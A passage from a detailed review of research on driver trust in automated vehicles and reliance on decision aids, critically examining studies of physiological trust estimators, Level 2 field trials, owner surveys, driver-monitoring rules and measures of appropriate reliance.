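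Physiological signals appeal to researchers because they can be recorded continuously whatever the driver is doing, even if the driver never touches the controls. But heart rate also changes with workload, stress and drowsiness, skin conductance changes with any kind of arousal, and brain signals change with mental effort and muscle movements.

*Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 59 students who played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car. Sensors on the foot and ear lobe recorded skin conductance and heart rate, and a headset recorded gaze. Every 25 seconds, the students rated their trust from 0 to 10. Over eight events, the car either detected every hazard, missed four, or gave four false alarms. Mean trust was 7.97 with correct takeover requests, 7.70 with false alarms and 5.60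 with misses.

The researchers trained a program to classify each rating as trust (5 or more) or distrust (below 5) from the signals in the preceding 25 seconds. They left out the group with false alarms, whose trust had not fallen significantly. Their best model was right 81.6% of the time and had an F1 score of 89.1%. The F1 score combines the share of "trust" predictions that were right with the share of trust ratings that the model classified correctly.

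These figures are only slightly better than a program would get by ignoring the sensors and always answering "trust", because 1,745 of the 2,229 ratings counted as trust.

| | Accuracy | F1 score | Distrust ratings detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, all ratings | 81.6% | 89.1% | about 31% |
| Always answering "trust", all ratings | 78.3% | 87.8% | 0% |
| Model, equal numbers of both | 74.8% | 75.9% | about 70% |
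| Always answering "trust", equal numbers | 50% | 66.7% | 0% |

The last column follows from the published precision and recall. With all the ratings, the model labelled about 332 of the 484 distrust ratings as trust, so a car that used it to find distrustful drivers would miss most of them. The result with equal numbers of trust and distrust ratings is better evidence that the signals contain some information about trust, since 74.8% is well above chance.

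It is less clear that the information concerns trust. The students whose car missed hazards trusted it less, but they also received half as many takeover requests, so they were interrupted less and perhaps had a lower workload. A model that detected how often the car had interrupted someone's game could therefore predict trust fairly well in this experiment, but it would fail in a car where interruptions and trust were unrelated. Ayoub and colleagues also don't say whether they kept all of a student's ratings together when they divided the data for testing. If they didn't, the model could have done well partly by recognising individual students' heartbeats.

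Another reason for doubt is that high skin conductance predicted high trust, whereas Walker and colleagues found lower skin activity in drivers who trusted the car more. The researchers suggest that students with the reliable car may have enjoyed Tetris more and so been more aroused. If so, the sensor was partly measuring arousal from the game. An estimator built on skin data from either experiment would move its trust estimate in the wrong direction in the other.

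A higher maximum heart rate, the most important signal in the model, also predicted higher trust. Ayoub and colleagues point to older findings that the heart speeds up when people shut out their surroundings, as a trusting driver absorbed in a game might. But if a faster heartbeat can mean either fear of the car or indifference to it, the estimator needs other information to distinguish the two. A useful test would be to make the game more exciting without changing the car and check whether the trust estimate stays the same, as it should.

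Brain signals raise a similar problem. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, recorded electrical brain activity and gaze from 13 people in a simulated car. The car first drove normally and then, in random order, aggressively (fast cornering, hitting the kerb) and hesitantly (long stops, braking too early). After each drive, participants completed the trust scale by Jian and colleagues. Aggressive driving lowered trust significantly, but hesitant driving did not (p = 0.77). Yet activity at the front of the brain fell significantly during both, in all four frequency bands the researchers examined.

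Li and colleagues interpret the different patterns of brain activity and gaze as signs of different kinds of distrust. A more cautious reading is that frontal activity changed whenever the car drove oddly, whether or not people trusted it less. The researchers themselves link this part of the brain to workload and the control of attention. With 13 participants, they could also have missed a modest fall in trust during the hesitant drive. The normal drive also always came first, so fatigue or familiarity could have contributed to both changes.

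The length of the hesitant drive is a simpler explanation for its gaze data than reduced trust. Participants made an average of 200.6 long fixations in that drive, compared with 114.9 in the normal drive, and the researchers suggest this may reflect reduced trust. But a car that creeps and stops takes longer to cover the same route, and people make more fixations of every kind in a longer drive. The average fixation was also shorter in the hesitant drive, at 549 milliseconds compared with 600.

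### Predicting when drivers will use the automation

Estimates of trust are hard to check because nobody can observe trust directly. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) therefore models trust together with reliance, since it is easy to check a prediction that the driver will switch the automation off. Sixteen people drove through a simulated city in a Level 3 car whose automation they could switch on and off freely. Construction zones made some stretches harder. At certain red lights and stop signs, the simulation paused and drivers rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload from 0 to 100. The researchers rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1.

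In the model, trust changes every second according to

T(next) = a × T(now) + b × d + c

where d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form. The driver uses the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, or perceived risk is below one, or workload is above one. That makes nine coefficients and three thresholds, or twelve parameters, which the researchers fitted separately for each driver.

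The workload threshold allows for operators who rely on a machine they don't trust because they are busy, as Lee and See describe. It mattered for only one of the sixteen drivers, probably because none of them had a secondary task. For most of the others, reliance depended on trust, perceived risk or both. Of the three states, trust generally changed most slowly and perceived risk fastest.

The model matched use of the automation more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. Here, too, a high score can be easy to get. The two drivers with perfect scores never crossed any of their thresholds in the model, so it predicted only that they would keep doing what they did at the start.

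Predicting new data was harder. For the seven drivers whom the model had described best, the researchers refitted it to the first half of the drive and used it to predict the second. Accuracy exceeded 80% for four drivers, including one for whom the model predicted all three takeovers. It was 67%, 41% and 36% for the other three, so the model was wrong more often than right for two drivers. One reason was that some drivers' ratings had hardly changed in the first half, which left little variation to fit the model to. The same problem would arise in a real car if a new owner had used it only on quiet roads.

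### A range instead of a single number

Jeevanandam and Jain's 2026 study used the same kind of experiment but changed what the estimator returns. A Kalman filter requires assumptions about how errors are distributed, which are hard to check with a few ratings from one driver. Their estimator requires only limits on how large the errors can be. It returns every combination of trust, perceived risk and workload that is compatible with the data, leaving out any of the three that don't affect that driver's reliance.

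In a simplified example that tracks only trust, a driver's trust lies between 0.55 and 0.70. Under the model, it can change by at most 0.02 in the next second, so the range widens to 0.53 to 0.72. The driver then keeps the automation on, which this driver has done only when trust was above 0.60, so the range narrows to 0.60 to 0.72. If the driver now reports trust of 0.65, and such reports are accurate to within 0.05, the range becomes 0.60 to 0.70.

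If the driver reports 0.80 instead, the report allows values from 0.75 to 0.85, and no value satisfies all the conditions. The program treats this as proof that the model is wrong for this driver and refits it with the new data. This is an advantage over a basic Kalman filter, which would average the conflicting estimates and report a smaller variance.

Twenty people took part, and none were told that the simulated car could complete the whole route without error. The researchers excluded five from the analysis because three never switched between manual and automated driving in the first part of the drive and two crashed. For eleven of the remaining fifteen drivers, the estimated range agreed with at least 75% of their later reports. Six of the eleven scored exactly 75%, which suggests that each of those scores is based on only about four reports.

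A range also has to be narrow to be useful, because one that covered the whole scale would agree with every report. The ranges agreed with every report for four drivers, but they covered an average of 0.4% of the possible combinations for one of these drivers and 38% for another. Only trust and risk affected the first driver's reliance, so that driver's ranges were about 6 points wide on each 100-point scale. The second driver's ranges show little except that some combinations are unlikely.

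The researchers also used the ranges to predict whether drivers would be using the automation 15 to 60 seconds later. They scored predictions by how often a random moment with the automation on received a higher predicted probability than a random moment with it off, so guessing would score 0.5. At 60 seconds, the new estimator averaged 0.82. A particle filter, which tracks a thousand possible mental states and weights them by probability, averaged 0.76, and the model without any updates averaged 0.68.

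The advantage over the particle filter is uncertain, since scores varied widely between drivers and the researchers report no significance test. At 15 seconds the averages were 0.74 and 0.72, and the particle filter had the slightly higher median. Oddly, predictions were better for a minute ahead than for 15 seconds. This may be partly because the researchers scored different moments at each time horizon. The model without updates makes the same prediction for a given moment no matter how far ahead it is, yet its median score rose from 0.73 to 0.82.

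### Ratings as the standard, and no measure of capability

All these estimators depend on self-reports, because researchers fit them to ratings, test them against ratings, or both. If drivers consistently rate their trust 10 points too high, an estimator that matches their ratings exactly will appear to have no error. Adding a heart-rate sensor doesn't fix this, because researchers still train the estimator to predict the same inflated ratings.

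Personal thresholds avoid part of this problem. As Jeevanandam and Jain point out, a predicted trust of 0.6 doesn't by itself show whether a driver's trust is high. But if that driver switches the automation on at 0.7, the prediction means they are close to switching it on, even if another driver would have rated the same feeling 0.4. However, the estimate then becomes a prediction of reliance, and two drivers who trust the car equally may have different thresholds because one is more confident in their own driving.

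The thresholds also don't show whether trust is appropriate. Jeevanandam and Jain imagine one driver with trust of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, and another with trust of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. They propose giving the first driver more time to take over, which is sensible because that driver is less likely to be ready. But the simulated car in their experiments never failed, so the first driver's trust would have been closer to what the car's reliability justified.

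Detecting overtrust requires an estimate of capability for the same situation and on the same scale. Even if researchers had one, its uncertainty would add to that of the trust estimate. The driver in the Kalman example has an estimated trust of 63.75, with a variance of 75. If the car's capability on the coming stretch is estimated at 55, with a variance of 50, the difference is 8.75 points, with a standard deviation of √(75 + 50), or about 11. Assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that this driver overtrusts the car is about 78%, so a car that warned every such driver would be wrong about 22% of the time.

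A more serious difficulty is that the estimate of capability would probably have to come from the car. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues assume that the car can detect its own false alarms and misses. It could do so afterwards, for example when it reaches the place where it reported an obstacle and detects nothing there. But overtrust is most dangerous before a miss. The car that approached the construction barrier in the Munich experiment showed no sign that anything was wrong. If such a car had compared the driver's high trust with its high estimate of its own capability, it would have classified that trust as appropriate.

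The comparison can still be useful when some of the system's limits are known. Engineers know that heavy rain or faded lane markings reduce capability, and a manufacturer can learn from its records where its cars often fail. An estimator could identify drivers who don't adjust to these limits.

### Cars that act on the estimate

Some researchers have built systems that respond to estimated trust. In *Context-Adaptive Management of Drivers' Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2020) used a Level 3 system that encouraged drivers when it estimated that they trusted it too little and warned them when it estimated that they trusted it too much. Trust rose in the first group and fell in the second, and drivers spent about 40% less time on average with miscalibrated trust.

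The researchers describe better performance and safety only as a potential benefit, and the 40% figure does not measure either. Time spent miscalibrated is only as accurate as the estimates of trust and capability used to calculate it. The messages can also affect the signals directly. If a driver obeys a message to watch the road and looks up from the tablet, any trust estimate based on gaze will fall, whether or not the driver trusts the car less.

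Jeevanandam and Jain are more optimistic, writing that systems that act on a person's estimated mental state have measurably improved performance and safety in several settings. They cite seven works, including work on mobile robots, a robot that clears tables with a human partner, and tutoring software. However, one of the seven is this same study of encouragement and warnings, so not all seven demonstrate better performance. They also haven't yet tested their own estimator in a car that responds to its estimates.

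A car may be able to improve drivers' calibration without estimating their trust. The display that Helldin and colleagues tested showed every driver how uncertain the automation was, and drivers took over faster when they needed to. A car that can measure its own capability well enough to detect overtrust can show that capability to everyone. Estimating trust becomes useful if constant information annoys drivers or they stop noticing it, because the car can use the estimate to warn only the drivers who need it.

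Researchers could test whether it helps to time a car's messages by each driver's estimated trust. One group would get messages timed this way, and the other would get the same number at times copied from another driver, so any difference between the groups would come from the timing. The researchers would need to count collisions and unnecessary takeovers, which don't depend on the trust estimate.

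## Drivers on public roads

Researchers have tested most trust estimators in simulators, where nobody gets hurt by trusting the car too much. On public roads the danger is real, people can use a system for months, and they decide for themselves whether to do other things while driving, such as eating. But researchers can't program a failure there and repeat it for every driver. They also don't know exactly how reliable the car is, and people who choose to use automation may differ from people who don't.

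Even a careful road test gives only a rough idea of a car's capability. AAA (2025), the US motoring organisation, drove cars with Level 2 systems in heavy traffic, for an average of 342 miles each. A notable event occurred every 3.2 miles on average, and the driver had to intervene in 85% of these events, or about once every 11 minutes. The most common problem was a poor response to another vehicle cutting in (every 8.6 miles), followed by poor lane centring (every 11.3 miles). These cars needed supervision, but the figures don't show how many interventions prevented a crash. They are also a poor guide to performance on an open motorway, since the cars averaged only 21 mph.

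### Simulators compared with roads

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, compared how long drivers took to switch between automated and manual control in a simulator and on the road, with no emergency in either setting. *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator*, which describes software used in the simulator experiment, reports that the switches took about 30% less time on the road.

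If the difference is similar for all drivers, a simulator can still show that one kind of training leads to faster takeovers than another, but its absolute times don't apply to the road. A researcher who used them as the norm would think that ordinary drivers on the road were unusually quick, and might wrongly infer that they distrusted the car. Real danger may have made the road drivers faster, but the cars and their controls also differed. The two groups were matched but consisted of different people, so the comparison can't show whether someone who is slow in a simulator is also slow on the road.

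Trust ratings from a simulator may not hold on the road either. Passengers' belief that a computer was driving affected their ratings mainly in the simulator but their gaze most on the road. The two measures would therefore have led researchers to opposite conclusions about which setting made people warier of automation.

### Four weeks in a borrowed car

Researchers often study ordinary use by lending volunteers a car fitted with cameras and letting them drive it as their own. Most of these studies are much smaller than the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, for which NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lent cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each.

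*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) studied ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The longer the volunteers used the system, the more likely they were to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit that took part in the research, reports in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that signs of disengagement more than doubled over the month.

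*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) compared these drivers (group A) with two later groups in the same cars. The study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. The researchers coded video from motorways and similar roads. In the table, "other tasks" means anything that needs the hands and eyes, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

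| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| Other tasks with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Other tasks with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Other tasks in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Other tasks in manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
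| Both hands off with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Both hands off with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

In groups A and B, the share of time drivers spent on other tasks while using Pilot Assist more than tripled. Reagan and colleagues conclude that drivers gave the road less attention once they had used the system enough to trust it. The pattern fits that account, but the evidence is thin. In the second fortnight, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a combined 36 minutes and spent 24.7% of that time, about nine minutes, on other tasks. Almost all of those nine minutes went on things like eating and grooming, so one or two long meals could have produced much of the increase. In group A, the overall increase in other tasks was not statistically significant.

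People also used Pilot Assist less in the second fortnight, which could have raised the percentages even if nobody's behaviour changed. For example, if a cautious driver spends 5% of the time on other tasks and a careless one 25%, and each uses the system for an hour, the average is 15%. If the cautious driver then stops using the system, the average rises to 25%. Reagan and colleagues suspect that something like this exaggerated the differences in the first trial, because some drivers tried the automation cautiously and then decided against it.

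Group C doesn't fit the idea that trust grows slowly. While using Pilot Assist, its drivers spent almost a third of their time on other tasks from the start. They also drove more than twice as much as the other groups, and researchers had emphasised the system's benefits to them, while telling groups A and B mainly about its limits. In the simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, introductions that differed in this way were enough to change how much drivers watched the road.

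Volvo had also updated the software twice by then. After the first update, the automated steering stayed on in places where it used to drop out, such as some curves and exits without lane markings. If group C trusted Pilot Assist more than group A had, some of the extra trust may have been justified. Drivers still shouldn't have spent a third of their time on other tasks, at least under the rules for Level 2, although the measure counts eating a sandwich while watching the road as another task, just like reading a message.

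Reagan and colleagues cite other studies on real roads, including Gaspar and Carney (2019). Together, these studies found that people using partial automation spent more time looking down or inside the car and controlled the steering wheel less. The evidence that people do more of other things with automation on therefore comes from more than these Volvos, but the cause of this behavior is harder to establish.

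### Learning, and choosing when to switch the system on

People tend to switch automation on when driving is easy, which is also when they tend to pick up their phones. Comparing automated and manual stretches of driving can therefore make automation look like the cause of phone use when both depend on the traffic.

*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* describes a way to separate the two. Thirty Utah commuters with no experience of Level 2 each drove one of five car models for six to eight weeks. Cooper and colleagues encouraged them to use the automation on motorways whenever they felt comfortable, except on one randomly chosen day each week, when they had to drive manually. The researchers compared these control days with days of similar weather when automation was allowed.

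Drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time when they could, and less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder. They texted significantly more, and showed significantly more visible tiredness, with automation on than in the stretches they chose to drive manually. With automation on, neither texting nor visible tiredness differed significantly from the control days, and neither did other tasks overall. Only listening to the radio was more common.

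Drivers' choice of when to use automation could produce this by itself. Suppose drivers text 10% of the time on quiet roads and 2% in heavy traffic, whether or not the automation is on, and 70% of the commute is quiet. If they use automation only on the quiet stretches, they will text 10% of the time with it on and 2% with it off. Automation would seem to multiply texting by five, although it had no effect. On a control day, which includes both kinds of road, they would text 7.6% of the time (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2).

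In the study, the control days also fell between the other two conditions for texting, tiredness and other tasks overall. As the example shows, comparing automated stretches with whole control days still makes automation look somewhat worse than it is. Despite this bias, the researchers found no significant increase in texting, though with thirty drivers they could have missed a real one. Comparing whole days with whole days would remove the bias.

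Phone use and other tasks that need hands and eyes became more common over the weeks, but when Cooper and colleagues compared against the control days, they found no sign that the increase depended on whether the automation was on. Texting was especially rare in the first week. Perhaps drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car, or forgetting about its cameras, rather than coming to trust the automation. In Reagan and colleagues' group C, non-driving tasks increased significantly in manual driving but not with Pilot Assist.

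The automation's warnings to hold the wheel or watch the road became more frequent over the weeks, and some drivers treated them as a nuisance to silence with a light touch on the wheel. Cooper and colleagues see the increase as a sign that drivers were becoming more comfortable with the system, but they describe the overall pattern of adaptation as functional rather than as overreliance.

Tests with the same project's drivers even suggest that automation can increase a driver's workload. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle* reports that a standard workload test, which measures reactions to a signal, indicated a higher workload with Level 2 automation than without it. The drivers may have been watching the car closely, in which case a poor score on this secondary task came from careful supervision.

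Some changes in drivers' behaviour happen too quickly to be the result of learning. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* reports on 16 people who drove their own Teslas in free-flowing motorway traffic. Immediately after they switched on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, they looked down and at the centre screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. Drivers choose when to use Autopilot, and comparing only the moments around the switch, in light traffic, reduces the effect of that choice. But a driver may still switch Autopilot on because they already want to look away, for example to read a message. MIT researchers quoted by ScienceAlert suggest that such changes might come from misunderstanding what the system can do, but data on glances and hand positions can't confirm this.

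Another MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that drivers' trust in Autopilot did not make them supervise it significantly worse. The study examined 18,928 moments when Autopilot was switched off and looked for difficult situations among them. According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of about 8,700 such situations and reacted quickly in another 4.5%. None of the responses were late or missing.

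This is good evidence that these drivers often took over in time, but much weaker evidence that they rarely failed to, because the researchers selected moments when Autopilot was switched off. The sample wouldn't include a moment when a driver missed a hazard, left Autopilot on and came to no harm. The study also covered only about 112,500 miles of automated driving. Even if it had captured every difficult situation, finding no failures in that distance would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one every 37,500 miles (the usual 95% limit, three divided by the distance). A driver who fails that rarely could go years without a failure, so finding none over that distance can't rule out the rare lapses that lead to crashes.

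### What owners report

Owners have used their cars for longer than most volunteers have, and researchers can ask them about trust directly. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1,137 responses to an online questionnaire, though only about 640 people answered most of the questions on trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 4.41 for the car keeping its speed and distance and 3.89 for it staying centred in its lane. On average, then, owners trusted one function more than the other, as people with high functional specificity do.

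AAA's tests suggest that the owners ranked these functions in the wrong order. Owners trusted speed and distance control more than lane centring, but in the tests, cars responded poorly to vehicles cutting in, which is a failure to control speed and distance, more often than they centred poorly in the lane. The comparison is only suggestive, since AAA tested later cars in dense traffic, and many owners probably had quieter roads in mind. Researchers could still use this method to check specificity without converting ratings into percentages, by comparing the order in which people trust a car's functions with the order in which those functions fail.

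Owners also said that they monitored the car most of the time (4.34) and seldom did other things (2.27). About 1% reported sleeping while the automation was on. These answers are probably too favourable, because the questionnaire began with an explanation that drivers must supervise the car and keep their eyes on the road. The sample was also unusual, since four fifths were men, 35% drove Teslas, and the researchers recruited at charging stations, in owners' clubs and among Toyota employees. Enthusiasts may trust their cars more than other owners do, but they may also know more about the cars' limits.

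People describe riskier behaviour in interviews. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla drivers described working on a laptop, or travelling 44 miles without looking up, while using Autopilot. The researchers found evidence of complacency with Autopilot but not with FSD Beta, a test version of Tesla's more ambitious software. If FSD Beta made more obvious mistakes, its users were right to watch it more closely, and the difference in complacency would be a sign of resolution. Confirming this would require records of how often each system failed on the roads these people drove.

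*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) summarises some results of the IIHS survey *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*. With the automation on, drivers tended to spend longer on things they weren't supposed to do, and to do them more often. They believed this was safer than doing the same things while driving manually. Many also misunderstood lockouts, in which a car disables its automation after the driver ignores repeated warnings.

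The belief about safety may be partly correct, even though it sounds like overtrust. Reagan and colleagues point out that, other things being equal, doing another task should be safer when the car helps with steering and braking than when it doesn't, though nobody has demonstrated this. Even if a driver is right that sending one text message is less dangerous with automation on, sending five could put them in more danger overall.

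The design of the car can also change behaviour without changing trust. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains that the Ford and Nissan systems it studied stay on when the driver steers slightly within the lane, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stop steering. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* reports that, in a survey of 1,260 owners, those whose systems stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel in some situations. A driver who lets go to keep the system steering doesn't necessarily trust it more. Owners also chose their cars, so some of the difference may have existed before they bought them.

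### Crash investigations

Reagan and colleagues report that US federal investigations, including reports by the National Transportation Safety Board from 2017 and 2020, found that inattention played a major part in several fatal crashes involving cars with partial automation. These reports show that drivers sometimes stop monitoring a Level 2 car, with fatal results, but they can't be used to estimate how many drivers overtrust their cars. Reagan and colleagues warn that these crashes aren't representative of all cars with the technology, and that it is still unclear whether partial automation makes drivers safer.

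One difficulty is that inattention doesn't prove overtrust, and investigators can't ask a driver who has died what they expected of the car.

Suppose, though, that investigators could identify overtrust perfectly. They would still see only the drivers who crashed. On the Swedish test track, all 21 drivers who hit the object reported high trust, but so did 25 of the 55 who avoided it. If p is the share of drivers who overtrust the car, and r is how many times more likely they are to crash than other drivers, then

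share of crashes involving overtrust = p × r / (p × r + 1 − p)

Investigators would expect to find overtrust in ten of twelve crashes (83%) if half of all drivers overtrusted the car and were five times as likely to crash as other drivers. They would expect the same result if only a tenth of drivers overtrusted it and were 45 times as likely to crash. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know how common overtrust is among drivers who didn't crash and how far each group drives with the automation on.

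### Rules on where drivers look

Regulators can require drivers to pay attention without first settling how common overtrust is. Older Level 2 systems, approved under UN Regulation No. 79, typically check whether the driver is holding the wheel. As Nkusi and colleagues explain, UN Regulation No. 171 requires newly approved systems to check where the driver is looking, using head position if the eyes aren't visible. A car may then let drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road. This matters to a growing number of people, since about 28% of cars newly registered worldwide in 2024 had a Level 2 system.

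Under Regulation No. 171, the car must warn a driver who looks away from the road for more than 5 seconds at a time. The protocol of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, adds a warning after a total of 10 seconds looking away within any 30-second period. The Munich simulator used both limits. Drivers could end a warning about a single long glance by looking at the road for 0.2 seconds, but had to look for 2 seconds to end a warning about the total.

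The limit on single glances away from the road would do little by itself. If looking back for 0.2 seconds is also enough to restart the count before a warning, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, look back for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely, watching the road only 4% of the time. The limit on total time looking away prevents this, but it treats two 5-second glances the same as ten 1-second glances, although the average delay in noticing a sudden failure is five times as long with the longer glances (0.83 seconds instead of 0.17).

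The limits also don't depend on what the car can do at that moment. Five seconds may be acceptable on an empty motorway but far too long beside roadworks with crossed lane markings. A driver who keeps to the limit everywhere obeys the rule but doesn't show resolution, which is trust that changes with the car's capability.

According to InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla*, no general rule in the United States permits people to sleep while a Level 2 system is on. States apply their own laws on inattentive or reckless driving, which cover what drivers do regardless of what they believe about the car. Police have stopped and cited drivers who were allegedly asleep with Autopilot on.

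### What drivers learn from being monitored

Mueller and colleagues studied how people respond to monitoring over time. Fourteen drivers with no experience of partial automation used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by whether the driver turned the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't, a message and a flashing light appeared on the screen. If the driver still didn't, the car added sounds, then finally slowed down and locked the driver out of the automated steering for the rest of the trip.

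The drivers received 3,858 alerts in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers thus learned to respond before the alerts became unpleasant. But in the seconds around first-stage alerts, the share of time they had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last, and the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do other things before the car alerted them.

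If that is right, the drivers became well calibrated to the monitoring system, which is different from learning when Autopilot would fail to steer or brake. It may even have made them less safe, since they learned how long they could look away without consequences. We can't tell from the study what they would have done without the alerts, because every car had them. The study was also small, and the number of alerts varied enormously between drivers, so a few people may account for much of the trend. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts.

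The alerts were a poor measure of inattention. In about half of the first-stage alerts where the driver's hands were visible, at least one hand was already on the wheel, but the driver hadn't turned it enough to prevent the alert. Drivers silenced 14% of all alerts with a scroll wheel and 3% with a knee or another part of the body. They also looked at the road less during a first-stage alert (56% of the time) than just before it (77%), because they looked at the screen where the alert appeared.

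Cameras that track a driver's eyes avoid some of these problems, since a knee on the wheel doesn't affect what they measure. But Reagan and colleagues' results show that improving one kind of behaviour may not improve another. Drivers in Group C got the most insistent warnings to hold the wheel and let go for only about four seconds at a time, yet they did the most other things while driving. A camera would probably have detected more of this. It would not have detected a problem with the drivers on the Swedish test track who watched an obstacle until they hit it, because they were looking at the road but were wrong about what the car would do.

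Enforcement also makes gaze less useful for measuring trust. If a car warns every driver who looks away for five seconds, one who would otherwise read for a minute and one who would look away for six seconds may both learn to look up after four, even though their trust in the car still differs. Something similar may have happened in the Munich simulator.

Enforcement is still useful. A driver who trusts the car too much but watches the road because the car requires it has a better chance of seeing a hazard than one who is reading. Enforcement might also improve trust indirectly, because a driver who is looking at a phone may never learn that the car drifted toward the lane marking. In traffic like that in AAA's study, a driver who has to watch would see something go wrong about every nine minutes, but on a quiet road the same driver might watch for weeks without seeing a failure.

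Researchers could test whether strict driver monitoring changes people's trust in a car or only their behaviour by lending people the same model with either strict or lenient monitoring. After a month, they would show both groups short videos of road situations and ask whether the car would cope with each. If the strictly monitored drivers predicted the car's failures better, watching more closely would have taught them about the car. If they only looked at the road more, and stopped when the warnings were switched off, the monitoring would have changed their behaviour but not their trust.

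## Decision aids and AI agents

A decision aid is a program that recommends an answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and leaves the decision to a person. If researchers know the correct answer, they can mark each recommendation, and each decision to follow it, as right or wrong. This makes reliance on decision aids easier to study than reliance on automated driving. A driver who looks at a phone for five seconds usually doesn't crash, so records from public roads seldom show whether relying on the car at that moment was a mistake.

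Suppose that Ann and Ben each decide the same 100 yes-or-no cases with an aid that is right in 80 of them.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 15 | 4 |
| All recommendations followed | 91 | 76 |
| Correct final answers | 81 | 88 |

Because each case has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the case right. Ann therefore scores 76 + 5 = 81 and Ben scores 72 + 16 = 88. Ben relies on the aid less than Ann does, but more appropriately.

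Asking people how much they rely on a decision aid would not show whether they rely on it appropriately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often (r = 0.425), but following more advice can mean following more wrong advice.

Someone who always follows an 80% reliable aid will get more cases right than someone who follows it a random 80% of the time, even though the second person's rate of following matches the aid's reliability. Out of 100 cases, the first would get 80 right and the second would get 68 (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20). Ben does better than either because 16 of his 24 rejections fall on wrong advice, compared with about five if he had rejected advice at random.

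### What the person would have answered alone

Ann may have followed many of the 76 right recommendations only because she already agreed with them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer both before and after they see the advice. They leave out cases where the first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid, and sort the rest into four outcomes.

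| | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, aid right | Correct AI reliance | Under-reliance |
| Person right, aid wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Each row gives one measure:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / all cases with the person wrong and the aid right

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / all cases with the person right and the aid wrong

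The example of Ann and Ben doesn't include their first answers, so suppose both were right at first in 60 of the 80 cases where the aid was right and in 16 of the 20 where it was wrong. Each would have scored 76 alone. Suppose also that neither changes an answer that matches the aid's. Ann then switches in 16 of the 20 cases where she should and in 11 of the 16 where she shouldn't, so her relative AI reliance is 80% and her relative self-reliance is 31%. Ben's figures are 60% and 100%. He made four errors when the aid was wrong, and he would have got those cases wrong without it too.

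Different first answers would change the result. If Ben had been right at first in 70 of the 80 cases, the same final answers would give him a relative AI reliance of only 20%, because he would have switched in two of the ten cases he first got wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group of 100 saw only the aid's prediction, and another of 99 also saw highlighting on the words that most influenced it.

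| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

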